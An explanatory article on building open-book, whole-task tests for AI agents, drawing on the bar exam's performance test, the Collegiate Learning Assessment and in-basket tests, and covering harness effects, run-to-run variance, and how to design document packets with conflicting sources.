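# Testing AI agents on whole tasks with open documents, conflicting sources and time limits

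## What an open-book test of whole-task ability is

In an open-book test of whole-task ability, the test taker gets a bundle of documents and a limited amount of time to produce one finished piece of work. US bar examiners have given a test of this kind since 1997. Researchers now build similar tests for AI agents, meaning language models that work in steps and use tools such as search, file reading and code.

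### A File, a Library and ninety minutes

The Multistate Performance Test (MPT) comes from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a nonprofit that writes bar exam materials. Fifty jurisdictions used it in 2023, according to The Bar Examiner's *The Multistate Performance Test (MPT)*, and it counts for 20% of the score on the older form of the Uniform Bar Examination. Each item lasts 90 minutes. The examinee gets a File, which holds the facts, and a Library, which holds the law. The File includes a memorandum from a supervising attorney that sets the assignment, and may also include interview transcripts, contracts, medical records, police reports or newspaper articles. The Library may contain cases, statutes, regulations and rules. The examinee uses both to write one document, such as a letter to a client, a brief, a will or a closing argument.

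Examinees don't need to know the relevant law beforehand, because the Library supplies enough of it. The difficulty comes from the documents. NCBE's *Preparing for the MPT* explains that the File mixes relevant facts with irrelevant ones, and that some facts may be ambiguous, incomplete or in conflict. The client's version of events may be unreliable. The supervising attorney's version may be too, and it is more likely to mislead an examinee because the attorney set the assignment. Some of the law in the Library may also be irrelevant. A good examinee notices when facts conflict or are missing and says where better ones could come from, while also applying the law, writing clearly and finishing on time.

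The MPT is being phased out, but the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination keeps its File, Library and conflicting facts. Ten jurisdictions gave the new exam for the first time in July 2026, and 2,640 people completed it, according to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026). Other jurisdictions will switch in stages, and The Bar Examiner (2026) puts the last MPT in February 2028. According to NCBE's *NextGen UBE Performance Tasks*, each task takes about 60 minutes, and performance tasks make up 30% of total points.

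Some of the new tasks also put a series of multiple-choice and short-answer questions before a shorter piece of writing, so the examinee no longer decides alone how to divide up the work. NCBE now expects examinees to identify sources of additional facts "when prompted to do so", a qualification missing from its description of the MPT. This changes what the task measures, because someone who would never have looked for a missing fact may still answer well when prompted.

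### From the in-basket to the document library

The Collegiate Learning Assessment, or CLA, uses the same format for college students and requires no professional training. Its performance task gives the student a role, a problem and a document library. In the example that Klein, Benjamin and colleagues, in *The Collegiate Learning Assessment*, describe, the student is assistant to the president of DynaTech, a company that makes instruments for aircraft. DynaTech was about to buy a small plane, the SwiftAir 235, when one of them had an accident. The library holds:

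- newspaper articles about the accident
- a federal report on in-flight breakups in single-engine planes
- an email from the president, and one from the salesperson who wants the plane
- charts of the plane's performance
- an article from a magazine for amateur pilots that compares it with similar planes
- pictures and descriptions of two SwiftAir models

The student writes a memo on whether the plane's type of wing leads to more breakups, what else might explain the accident, and whether DynaTech should buy the plane. Scorers accept more than one recommendation if the evidence supports it. A few students pointed out that a crash of DynaTech's own plane, flying with DynaTech's own instruments, would hurt the company's image, which wasn't mentioned in any of the documents.

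The test includes unreliable material by design. Shavelson (2012), in *Assessing business-planning competence using the Collegiate Learning Assessment as a prototype*, explains that a document in the library may be untrustworthy, be irrelevant, or invite a known error of judgment, such as mistaking correlation for causation. Another CLA task includes data that invite this mistake. A mayor wants more police, and his opponent points to data showing that places with more police also have more crime. A student who reads every number in the chart correctly can still give the mayor bad advice by assuming that more police cause more crime.

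The current version, CLA+, allows 60 minutes for the performance task and adds 30 minutes of multiple-choice questions about other documents. The Council for Aid to Education (2025), which runs the test, writes each task so that students can argue a case using only the supplied information. Part of the score is for spotting conflicting information and judging how reliable a source is.

The CLA resembles the bar exam because Klein, who had developed performance measures for the California bar exam in the early 1980s, and his colleagues modeled the CLA's tasks partly on those measures. The tasks also descend from the older in-basket test, and Shavelson called their bundle of documents an "in-basket". *Evaluation of Officer Performance at the Air University* (Frederiksen, 1954) reports on an eight-hour test that about 500 US Air Force officers took. Each officer played four roles in a fictitious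 wing, from commanding officer to director of materiel. *Research in Support of Curriculum Development in a Selected Service School* (Frederiksen, Saunders and Wand, 1955) describes the test materials, which included background on the wing, papers from its files, and an in-basket of letters and memoranda for each role. The officer wrote the replies he would have written on the job. *The Business In-Basket Test* (Ward, 1959) describes a business version that the Educational Testing Service, where Frederiksen worked, had made with the telephone company AT&T.

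Frederiksen (1963), in *Correlates of Factors in In-Basket Performance*, explained why a test would use an invented air base. Real life gives the experimenter too little control, and the usual laboratory experiment simplifies too much. A simulation keeps much of the complexity while giving every test taker the same conditions. That is still the best argument for a fixed packet of documents. However, the in-basket scores mostly described how an administrator worked (procrastinating, directing subordinates, consulting superiors). Deciding which document to believe is a much larger part of the CLA and the MPT.

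### The vocabulary

Suppose the assistant to DynaTech's president is an *agent*. Given the SwiftAir packet, it might open the federal report, search it for the wing type, run a few lines of code to convert breakup counts into rates, and then draft the memo. The model inside the agent only reads and writes text, in units called *tokens*. A short common word is usually one token, and an odd one like "SwiftAir" will probably split into several. The software around the model, called the *harness*, gives it tools, runs its steps and enforces limits. Many researchers call it a "scaffold". When the model writes a request to open the federal report, the harness fetches the file and adds its text to what the model reads next. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the agent harness, which lets the model act, from the evaluation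 harness, which runs the test and grades it.

The SwiftAir memo is a *whole-task test*, which requires a finished piece of work that draws on several abilities at once. Each item in a *separate-skill test* targets one ability. Such a test could use the same packet, with one item on how many breakups the federal report lists for one type of wing and another on which of two authors stands to gain from the sale. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which classifies 283 standard tests for language models, makes nearly the same distinction for agents when it separates "specific" from "integrated" assessment.

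A test is *open-book* if the test taker may consult documents while working. A *closed packet* is a fixed set of documents that contains everything the task needs, with no outside search allowed. The MPT is open-book and has a closed packet. An agent test that allows web search is open-book but has no closed packet, and the same is true of a lawyer's ordinary work. The *budget* is the limit on an agent's work in clock time, tokens, turns or money, such as ninety minutes or 200,000 tokens.

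*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. If students who read only the salesperson's email got the same marks as students who weighed all the evidence, the memo would be a poor measure of weighing evidence, however realistic it looked. The Council for Aid to Education adds that validation applies to a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular purpose, not to the test itself. For example, scores can support claims about a group well before they can support claims about its individual members. Frederiksen judged the Air Force test suitable for comparing group averages. The first CLA reported results for colleges rather than individual students, and only the 2013 redesign aimed at reliable results for each student.

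### When the test taker is an AI agent

Language models, most famously GPT-4, have also taken the bar exam, but a packet written for people is a different test when an agent takes it.

The most obvious difference between a human examinee and a model is speed. Ninety minutes is short enough that a human has to choose what to skim, and choosing well is part of the skill being tested. A model can read a whole File and Library in seconds, so the same limit may put no pressure on it at all. An agent test needs a tighter budget or a much bigger packet to create time pressure.

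For people, a Library that supplies the law removes any advantage from having memorized it. A model, however, may have seen the documents in training, or even the task. Ni and colleagues count inflated scores from leaked test data among the main problems of current benchmarks. An agent that recalls how a real case came out can write a sound memo without resolving any of the conflicts in the packet. Test writers can reduce this risk by inventing the facts, but only until someone publishes the task. Klein and colleagues, for example, print the DynaTech assignment in their paper, and Shavelson reprints it in his.

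An agent can also take the same test a hundred times, starting fresh each time, which no human test allows. Agent tests need this repetition because results vary between runs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example with 15 simulated customer-service tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.733, and a complete rerun with nothing changed scored 0.867, a difference of two tasks. Repetition also separates being able to do a task once from being able to do it every time, and which of these matters depends on whether one good memo is enough. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts, whose chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%.

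The harness is the least familiar complication. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). Some such gaps may be noise between runs, and *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) rightly notes that earlier comparisons mostly relied on single runs. Its own experiments compared harness effects with the variation between plain reruns. Real effects remained for particular pairings of model and harness, but their direction changed from model to model. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test built on scientific workflows, ran four models in two harnesses and found the same inconsistency. Test builders therefore have no standard correction to apply.

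How much the harness changes a ranking of models depends on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated how closely different harnesses agree on which models are best, with values near 1 meaning close agreement. The estimate was 0.852 on one benchmark and 0.151 on another, although the second figure is very uncertain (its interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577). A builder of document packets can't assume that harnesses will agree strongly or weakly on a new test, so it is safest to name the harness with every model's score.

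Technical faults can disrupt human exams as well. At the first sitting of the NextGen bar exam, an infrastructure fault at a convention center in Yakima, Washington, kept 647 applicants from taking the test. The state bar canceled their session and announced other options for them. An agent with a faulty connection to the test may simply receive zeros. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with the full one.

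### Measuring how abilities combine

Whole-task tests are appealing because they might show how abilities work together, which separate-skill tests miss. But a single score can't show this. Suppose an agent reads tables flawlessly and spots self-interested sources when tested on each skill separately, but trusts the salesperson's figures when it writes the SwiftAir memo. It may have failed because it had to do both jobs at once, because the packet was long, or because it wasn't told to be suspicious. A good memo is no easier to interpret, since the agent may have remembered or guessed the answer.

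Frederiksen had a version of this problem in 1963. He needed a simulation because real life was hard to observe, so he could not easily check the simulation against real life. Instead, he looked at whether in-basket scores related in sensible ways to other measures of the same people. The Council for Aid to Education has made a similar comparison within CLA+. The performance task and the multiple-choice section both draw on documents and aim to measure the same critical-thinking skills, but their scores correlate at only about 0.40 to 0.50. Measurement error alone doesn't explain this, because with the reliabilities the Council reports, 0.92 and 0.79, two measures of exactly the same thing could correlate at up to about 0.85.

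The performance task may measure how well students combine skills, but two of its three subscores are for writing, which the multiple-choice section doesn't test. The 0.92 is also less impressive than it looks, because it measures how consistent three ratings of one piece of work are with each other, not how the same student would do on a different packet. Either fact could explain much of the gap, even if combining skills plays no part in it.

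Can a test of this kind measure how abilities work together, beyond whether each one is present? What would its builder have to show to convince a skeptic that it does?

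## One whole task or several separate skill tests

The SwiftAir memo takes at least five abilities: finding the relevant pages, reading the tables, turning breakup counts into rates, noticing who stands to gain from the sale, and writing a recommendation that follows from the evidence. A builder could test each ability separately with short, cheap questions. If the five scores accurately predicted how often the agent would write a good memo, the builder wouldn't need the more expensive whole-task test.

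### Why separate scores don't fix the joint score

Suppose the agent succeeds at each of the five abilities on 95 of 100 packets, and a good memo needs all five. If failures are independent, so that an agent that misreads a table is no more likely than usual to miss the salesperson's motive, we would expect about 77 good memos (0.95⁵ = 0.774). Real failures may overlap more or less than that. If the agent fails at all five abilities on the same five packets, perhaps because the scans are barely legible, the other 95 memos are good. If it never fails at more than one ability on the same packet, the failures spread over 25 packets and only 75 memos are good.

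In general, if n abilities have success rates p₁, …, pₙ, the joint rate can lie anywhere between

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) and min(p₁, …, pₙ).

Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. Separate scores can't narrow them, because they record how often each ability fails and leave out where.

| Success rates of the abilities | Failures never overlap | Failures independent | Failures overlap fully |
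|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 95% | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| Ten at 95% | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| Five at 80% | 0% | 33% | 80% |
| Four at 95%, one at 70% | 50% | 57% | 70% |

When failures are rare, assuming they are independent gives close to the lowest possible success rate on the whole task, because rare independent failures seldom coincide. Multiplying the success rates for separate abilities therefore underestimates the whole-task rate if an agent's failures cluster on the hard packets. With weaker abilities, the range of possible whole-task rates is too wide to be useful. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on each of five abilities could still write no good memos.

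The bounds also assume that each ability works as well inside the task as it does alone. In the last row, it doesn't. An agent might spot the salesperson's motive 95% of the time when asked about it, but only 70% of the time when it isn't asked and also has tables to work through. The joint rate then can't exceed 70%, which is below the lower bound from the original five scores. Errors can also matter less than the bounds assume. An agent that gets a rate wrong may notice while writing that the result is absurd, and fix it.

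The lower bound gives the builder a rough check. If five abilities each score 95% alone and the whole task scores well below 75%, no pattern of overlap among the failures can explain the result. Either some ability works worse inside the task or the task needs an ability that isn't on the list. But a whole-task score of 80% gives the builder almost no information about how the abilities combine.

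### What separate tests do well

Separate tests are much cheaper than whole tasks. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) estimated in *PACE* that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs about $1.19 per task on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, and less than a cent per question on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. A builder could ask about 130 of those questions for the price of one repair. Asking more questions reduces random error in the score. A program can also mark multiple-choice answers, whereas a memo needs a rubric and somebody to apply it.

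Separate skill tests should also be better at showing what went wrong. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, tested this on a working agent that takes food and drink orders. They divided the software around the model into layers, such as the one that splits an order into sub-goals, and wrote a group of checks for each. They then broke one layer at a time and reran all 238 checks. For six of the seven faults, the overall pass rate fell by 1.7 to 5.9 percentage points, while the pass rate on the broken layer's own checks fell by 25 to 91 points. The seventh fault was in the layer that matches customers' words to standard entries, which many other layers depend on, and it lowered the overall pass rate by 26 points.

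The experiment doesn't show that a whole-task test would have missed the six smaller faults. Of the 238 checks, 225 tested a single layer and never called the language model, so the "overall" rate was mostly an average of separate tests. The rate barely moved because the failed checks were averaged with many that the fault didn't affect. For example, breaking the layer that turns away unsuitable requests made 4 of its 11 checks fail, which is only 1.7% of 238. If every order had to pass through a broken layer, the share of completed orders could have fallen sharply. Averaging many separate skills into one number can hide a serious fault in one of them, and this applies equally to an index built from separate benchmarks.

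The same agent's history shows the weakness of separate tests. After a change to its confirmation step, it failed to place an order in about half of rounds, even though the customer had said "confirm". An AI judge's scores for live conversations barely reflected the problem, and people found it by reading the conversations. The layer checks would have missed it too, because the group for that layer was empty, though Zhang and colleagues' software does report an empty group as uncovered, not as 100%. They also recreated two other faults from the agent's past, and neither changed the result of any group. Separate tests only catch faults in the abilities that somebody thought to list. Counting the orders placed, a very simple whole-task measure, would have caught the confirmation fault. Zhang and colleagues keep end-to-end tests for judging success and recommend layer checks for development,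 where speed matters. In their tests, 225 checks ran in 2.4 seconds, while one live conversation took a median of 73 seconds.

### The case for keeping the task whole

The designers of the Collegiate Learning Assessment thought that splitting up the task would destroy what they wanted to measure. Klein and colleagues argued that critical thinking, analysis and writing are so intertwined in a performance task that separating them produces artificial tasks. They compared this to driving, which takes much more than knowing the rules of the road and being able to steer, brake and read gauges. They conceded that separate tests are, at least in theory, better at isolating problems. The driving comparison supports giving a road test but not dropping the written one, and many countries require learners to pass both.

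In *Returning to Learning in an Age of Assessment*, Benjamin, Chun and colleagues (2009) defended the decision not to break the whole-task score into sub-scores. They imagined a student whose answer never mentions a key table. Perhaps the student couldn't read the table, didn't see that it mattered, couldn't put its importance into writing, or wasn't trying. The answer looks the same in each case, so a low sub-score for "analysis" would be a guess. They suggested that teachers who wanted a diagnosis use similar tasks in class, where they could watch students work. The redesigned test, CLA+, does report sub-scores.

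Language testers had a similar argument in the early 1960s. The linguist Robert Lado favored testing sounds, grammar and vocabulary point by point. The psychologist John Carroll's *Fundamental Considerations in Testing for English Language Proficiency of Foreign Students* (1961) called this the discrete-point approach and contrasted it with an integrative one, which tests whether the person communicates successfully overall. A learner can know every rule on a discrete-point test and still be unable to follow a lecture. Carroll wanted tests to include both approaches.

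John Oller went much further in *Language Tests at School* (1979), arguing that language loses essential properties when a tester takes it apart. He preferred dictation and cloze tests, in which the reader fills in words missing from a passage. He also proposed that a single general ability lies behind nearly all language performance. His evidence was that scores on very different language tests rose and fell together, so one statistical factor accounted for most of the variation. Critics, including Carroll, replied that Oller's method tended to exaggerate the first factor. By 1983 Oller had conceded that the strong version of his claim was wrong. Studies with better methods, notably by Lyle Bachman and Adrian Palmer, found both a general factor and more specific abilities.

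Anyone comparing AI agents could easily repeat Oller's mistake. If the agents range from weak to strong, the strong ones will tend to do better on every test, so the scores will correlate even if the tests require quite different abilities. That correlation doesn't make separate tests redundant or show that the abilities combine well. Work by Charles Alderson in 1979 suggested that readers often filled the gaps in cloze tests using only the few words on either side, so a test can present a whole passage without requiring anyone to understand it.

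### Sub-scores from a whole task

A compromise would be to keep the memo whole and grade it on several abilities at once. Employers have long done this in assessment centers. Job candidates work through several exercises, often including an in-basket, and after each one trained assessors rate them on traits such as planning and leadership. If the ratings measure traits, a candidate's planning score on the in-basket should resemble their planning score in the group discussion more closely than it resembles their leadership score on the in-basket.

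In *Constructs and Assessment Center Dimensions* (1982), Paul Sackett and George Dreher examined ratings from three organizations and found that ratings of different traits in the same exercise agreed better than ratings of the same trait in different exercises. Many later studies found the same pattern, although researchers still disagree about its cause and about how much the ratings reflect traits. Assessors may let one overall impression influence every rating in an exercise, or people may really plan well in one situation and badly in another.

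Either explanation makes sub-scores from a single packet less reliable. Suppose an agent's SwiftAir memo gets 2 out of 5 for handling numbers and 2 out of 5 for judging sources. An early misreading of the federal report could have lowered both scores. A grader who reads the whole memo before scoring anything could also mark down a good source judgment because the conclusion is wrong. Using a separate grader for each ability would help with the second problem but not the first.

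Sub-scores are more believable when the builder averages each one over many different packets. The builder can also test them as Sackett and Dreher did. Scores for "judging sources" should correlate with each other across packets more strongly than they correlate with scores for "handling numbers" within a packet. If they don't, the builder should report one score per task and look elsewhere for a diagnosis.

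### Supplying the missing pieces

Unlike the CLA's designers, the builder of an agent test can check the log to see whether the agent opened the file with the key table. Because each run starts fresh, the builder can also repeat the task with the table already read correctly and see whether the memo improves.

*ADRA-Bank* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests both whole research tasks and separate skills. It has 200 tasks in ten academic fields, each based on a published paper. For each task, experts wrote a research question, a correct plan of five to ten steps, a list of the right sources, and 15 to 20 true-or-false claims for checking the finished report. In the whole-task version, an agent makes its own plan, finds its own sources and writes a report from them, so early mistakes carry forward. In the isolated version, a model gets the correct plan before searching, or the correct plan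 and sources before writing.

The results compare OpenAI's and Google's 2025 research agents, which did the whole task, with models from the same companies that were given the right plan and sources. The main measure of reasoning was F1, which falls when a report gets claims wrong or leaves them out. Both agents scored about 48 out of 100, while OpenAI's o3 scored 54 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56 with the plan and sources provided. By this measure, most of the shortfall remained even when poor planning and searching could not have caused it. Accuracy rose more with this help, from 60% to 78% for Google and from 59% to 72% for OpenAI.

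These differences don't cleanly measure the harm from earlier mistakes, because the research agents and the bare models were different systems. A builder can avoid this problem by running the same agent in the same harness on both the whole task and the separate tests. It is also hard to decide what counts as a correct answer on a separate test. No model scored above 29 for planning, and the benchmark's creators conclude that planning is the main bottleneck. But the "correct" plan follows the outline of one paper, and a sensible researcher could have planned the work differently. The retrieval scores also depend heavily on the target. The agents found the right source in 62% to 76% of the tasks where the target was a single paper, but their accuracy was below 4% where it was the full bibliography of a review article.

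A closed packet makes this easier. The number of breakups listed in the federal report has only one correct value, so the builder can supply it without imposing a whole way of working.

### Predicting the whole from the parts

Perhaps the builder doesn't need to know how abilities combine if separate scores predict the result well enough. Song and colleagues make the best case for this. For each of four agent benchmarks, they used statistics to select 100 questions from 19 non-agent benchmarks, choosing those whose answers best predicted a model's average score on the agent benchmark. They tested the method by predicting each of 14 models' scores from data on the other 13. The predictions were off by 3.8 points on average, and their rank correlation with the true scores was 0.81 (1 would mean a perfect ranking). Asking the questions cost less than 1% of a full agent evaluation.

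That's impressive for someone choosing among models, but it doesn't replace the whole-task test, because the method needs whole-task scores from earlier models before it can select any questions. The method may also fail on new models that differ from the earlier ones. The selected questions do little to explain why an agent succeeds. For SWE-bench Verified, which involves only text, the method relied heavily on visual puzzles and questions about web pages because these happened to separate the strong models from the weak.

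Predicting an average is also much easier than predicting a single result. Klein and colleagues found that scores on the CLA's performance tasks correlated with scores on the SAT, a college admissions test, at about 0.55 for individual students but about 0.9 for college averages.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model would answer individual questions correctly. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, including logical reasoning, identifying relevant information, and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to a top level of 5 or more. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions that demand no more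 than that level on the other scales. In the simplest version, a model with abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) on four scales should fail a task with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0), because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2.

For each of 15 language models, they trained a separate statistical model on the demand ratings to predict which questions the language model would get right. They measured success by AUROC, which is how often the predictor gives a better chance to a question the language model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The predictor scored 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. That is accurate enough to be useful, and on new material the predictor beat others that worked directly from the question's text. However, the collection contained few tasks that require an agent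 to act and adapt, so these scores can't be applied to a document packet.

Zhou and colleagues also object that bundling ten simple additions and giving credit only when all ten are right makes a test much harder without requiring any more mathematical ability. If an agent gets each addition right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets only 60% of the bundles right. A long packet can lower scores in the same way. A whole task measures more than consistency over many steps only if later steps depend on earlier ones, as the SwiftAir recommendation depends on which breakup figures the agent decided to trust.

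Later work has moved closer to real tasks and agents. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, profiled six AI systems and asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most in their work. They used importance ratings because rating the demands of everyday work is rarely practical. Their scores therefore show whether a system is strong in the abilities that matter most, but not whether it is strong enough to do the work. They recommend using the scores to choose what to pilot, not to replace the pilot. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts success on individual coding tasks by adding an ability score for the model to one for the harness. This assumes that a harness has the same effect on every model, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that a harness can help one model and hurt another.

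The most direct test of whether separate abilities predict performance on whole tasks comes from banking. In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026; not the Guo and Xu of the ADRA-Bank team) studied 15 models that handled requests from simulated bank customers. They gave each model seven scores from ordinary benchmarks, for abilities such as reasoning and selecting information, and seven for its conduct during the banking tasks, such as choosing the right action, keeping track of the situation and recovering from errors. They then predicted each model's average task score using a predictor trained only on other companies' models.

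| Information used | Rank correlation with task score | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the other companies' models | – | 8.5 |
| Benchmark scores | 0.42 | 6.9 |
| Conduct during the tasks | 0.69 | 4.8 |
| Both | 0.78 | 4.6 |

Ordinary benchmarks explained some of the models' ranking but left most of it unexplained. Some models also behaved consistently better or worse than their benchmarks predicted. Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall conduct score was 13.7 points below the prediction and Claude Fable 5's was 8.0 points above it. The ranking of these gaps stayed stable when the researchers divided the tasks into separate groups. The gaps could arise because models differ in how well they apply their abilities within a whole task, or because the benchmarks were a poor match for banking. The reasoning score, for instance, came from very hard academic questions.

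Conduct scores gave the better prediction, but they came from the same runs as the task scores. A builder therefore gets them only after the agent has done the whole task, which makes the prediction less useful. The scores also didn't reliably show what to fix. When Guo and colleagues corrected or damaged a single step and let the agent continue from there, the average final score usually didn't change.

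### Which test to use

The choice depends on what the builder wants to be able to say.

- **The agent can do this job.** Use whole tasks that resemble the job. Separate scores can rule out hopeless candidates cheaply, but they can't establish that the remaining ones will succeed.
- **This part of the agent needs fixing, or the latest change broke it.** Use separate tests, report each score on its own, and mark any ability that has no test. Run some whole tasks as well, to catch faults that aren't on the list.
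- **The agent can, or can't, use these abilities together.** Use both kinds of test, with the same packets, agent and harness.

For the third claim, the builder can do better than the Fréchet bounds by asking the agent the five separate questions about each of 100 packets, with every question in a fresh session. Suppose each ability again scores 95%, and the agent gets all five questions right on 85 packets. That count already accounts for packets that were hard for several abilities at once. If the agent then writes only 60 good memos from the same packets, hard packets can't explain the gap of 25.

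The builder can narrow down the cause of the gap by giving the agent one correct piece at a time. If the number of good memos jumps once the agent has the right breakup rates, the agent was having trouble getting those rates during the full task. If it jumps only after a note that the salesperson stands to gain, the agent probably could judge the source but didn't think to do so. Some of the gap may still come from the length of the task, so before claiming that the abilities interfere with each other, the builder also needs to test for interaction effects by adding the difficulties one at a time and then together.

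## Choosing the documents

Comparing an agent's separate answers with its whole memo only works if the packet supports both. If the packet lacks a fact that the decision needs, good agents fail along with bad ones. If one page gives away the answer, bad agents pass. A builder can guard against both problems by working in this order:

1. Fix the decision that the finished work has to reach.
2. List every fact the decision depends on.
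3. Spread those facts over several documents, so that no single document is enough.
4. Add the kind of irrelevant material that a real file would contain.
5. Check that a person who has only the packet can reach the answer.

### A model from education

The International Performance Assessment of Learning (iPAL), a consortium of volunteers, mostly academics, has developed the CLA's approach into a general framework. An iPAL task has a storyline, a challenge, a portfolio of documents and a scoring rubric. The storyline is a simplified version of a real situation, and the challenge is what the test taker must produce. In one task, the fictional country of Dorado has to decide whether to admit more refugees, amid fears that its reception centers attract crime. The test taker lists the arguments on each side, recommends a policy, cites the documents that support each point, and suggests what further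 information would help.

As in the CLA, the documents differ in trustworthiness, relevance and how likely they are to cause an error of judgment. Dorado's seven documents include relevant crime statistics from the national statistics bureau and a newspaper story about rising crime by foreigners. The designers class the newspaper story and an extract from an OECD report as irrelevant and biased, so a test taker can't do well just by trusting official documents and ignoring newspapers. The rubric has a scale for each of these three properties, plus scales for weighing perspectives, considering consequences and arguing coherently, and a document that affects none of the scales only makes the task longer.

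The framework doesn't explain how to keep accidental clues and gaps out of the documents, but the Council for Aid to Education's *Architecture of the CLA Tasks* describes a simple method. Writers keep a list of what each document should contain, and use it to check that every item is clearly there and that the document contains nothing unintended. They then pilot the task, partly to find unintentionally ambiguous information.

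The CLA task about the mayor and his opponent shows how much can depend on one item. A police table covering five zip codes shows more robberies and burglaries where a larger share of residents use drugs. That seems to support the opponent, who wants to spend money on drug treatment. But the table also gives crimes per 1,000 residents, and these rates show no such pattern. If the task writer left out the rates, even an excellent student couldn't find the flaw in the opponent's argument.

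CLA writers adjust the documents until students can defend three or four conclusions, some better than others. For an agent test, a single gold answer is easier to grade and makes mistakes easier to trace, but it requires documents that rule out every other answer.

In the Council for Aid to Education's *Sample Assessment* (2022), the student runs a small city's parks department and must decide whether to keep supporting a wilderness program or move the money to an after-school sports program. One question lists several facts and asks whether each is relevant and whether the documents provide it. For example, the city pays for the wilderness program's insurance, but none of the six documents gives the cost. The documents do mention a donor's $70,000, but the donor won't let it go to any other program. A task builder can ask the same two questions about each fact when putting together a new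 set of documents. If the task has one gold answer, the documents should include every relevant fact, unless noticing a gap is part of the task.

Such gaps are easy to overlook. In the parks packet, the emergency room treated 2 students from the wilderness program and 24 from the sports program over a year. The wilderness program takes about 35 students a year, and the sports program takes up to 200 a semester. If the same 200 attend both semesters, 12% of them needed treatment, about twice the wilderness program's 5.7%. If each semester brings 200 new students, the rate is 6%, almost the same as the wilderness program's. The ambiguity doesn't matter much when the task is to write a letter that can argue either way, but a task with one gold answer would need a sentence in the packet saying whether the same students attend both semesters.

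The best way to check a task is to have somebody else do it. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, audited the software-repair test SWE-bench Pro and found that in 141 of its 731 tasks the main defect was a hidden test that required something the instructions never mentioned. They gave each rewritten instruction to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, and kept the new wording only if that engineer's work passed the hidden tests. For a document packet, a colleague who doesn't know where the traps are can write the memo and mark the passage each fact came from.

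### An invented packet: the supplier's contract

An invented example illustrates the five steps. A purchasing manager wants to know whether a supplier's contract renews automatically, which happens only if at least 90% of deliveries in the review period were on time. The agent must write a one-page memo that gives the decision, the number and percentage of on-time deliveries, and the reason for rejecting any conflicting figure.

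| Fact the decision needs | Where the agent can find it |
|---|---|
| The 90% threshold and the review period | Contract, renewal clause |
| A delivery is on time if the truck passes the buyer's gate by the due time | Contract, definitions |
| The due time of each delivery | Purchase orders |
| The actual arrival time of each delivery | Gate log |
| An amendment counts only if both sides have signed it | Contract, general terms |
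| Nobody has signed an amendment | Register of signed contract documents |

The gate log and purchase orders together show that 22 of 25 deliveries were on time. The gold answer is therefore an on-time rate of 88% and no automatic renewal.

Two other documents support the opposite conclusion. A performance dashboard shows 24 of 25 deliveries on time, or 96%, because it uses each truck's scheduled arrival time, as a note under the chart explains. An unsigned draft amendment would exclude one late delivery, held up by a road closure, which would give 22 of 24, or 91.7%. That delivery is the only one the dashboard shows as late, because the carrier had rescheduled it for after its due time. The packet also includes, as filler, an insurance certificate, a price list and some emails about damaged packaging.

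Trusting either misleading document pushes the figure over 90% and reverses the decision. The figure in the memo also shows where the agent went wrong:

| Figure | Calculation | What the agent relied on |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 22 of 25 | Gate log and signed contract (correct) |
| 96% | 24 of 25 | Dashboard |
| 91.7% | 22 of 24 | Gate log and draft amendment |
| 100% | 24 of 24 | Dashboard and draft amendment |

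The memo has to include the count as well as the percentage. An agent that used the right documents but misread one late arrival in the log would get 23 of 25, or 92%. An agent that trusted an unsigned draft would get 91.7%, which also rounds to 92%. Without the count, a grader couldn't tell which error the agent had made.

The register is easy to leave out. An unsigned draft doesn't prove that nobody signed a later copy, so without the register an agent could reasonably decline to give a firm answer.

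### Closed packet, fixed collection or open web

The supplier packet has about ten files, and an agent can read them all, so it tests weighing documents well but finding them poorly. To test finding as well, the builder can hide the files in a collection too large to read through, or let the agent search the web.

| | Realism | Repeatability | Leakage of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small closed packet | Good for weighing sources, poor for finding them | High | Low if the facts are invented and unpublished |
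| Large fixed collection | Good for both, but nothing in it changes | High if the search tool also stays the same | Depends on the collection and on what the model remembers |
| Open web | Highest | Low | High once the questions are public |

*CAFE* (2026) notes that live search reflects how people really browse, but that its changing results make controlled comparisons hard. Two agents tested a month apart may see different pages, and the later agent may fail because a page has disappeared.

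In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by building a fixed document collection for BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of hard fact-finding questions. They had a model search for pages supporting each clue in a question. Human annotators then marked the passage that justified each clue and confirmed that the passages together answered the whole question. If something was missing, the annotators searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. Of the 1,005 questions that reached this stage, 830 passed. The work took 14 annotators more than 400 hours.

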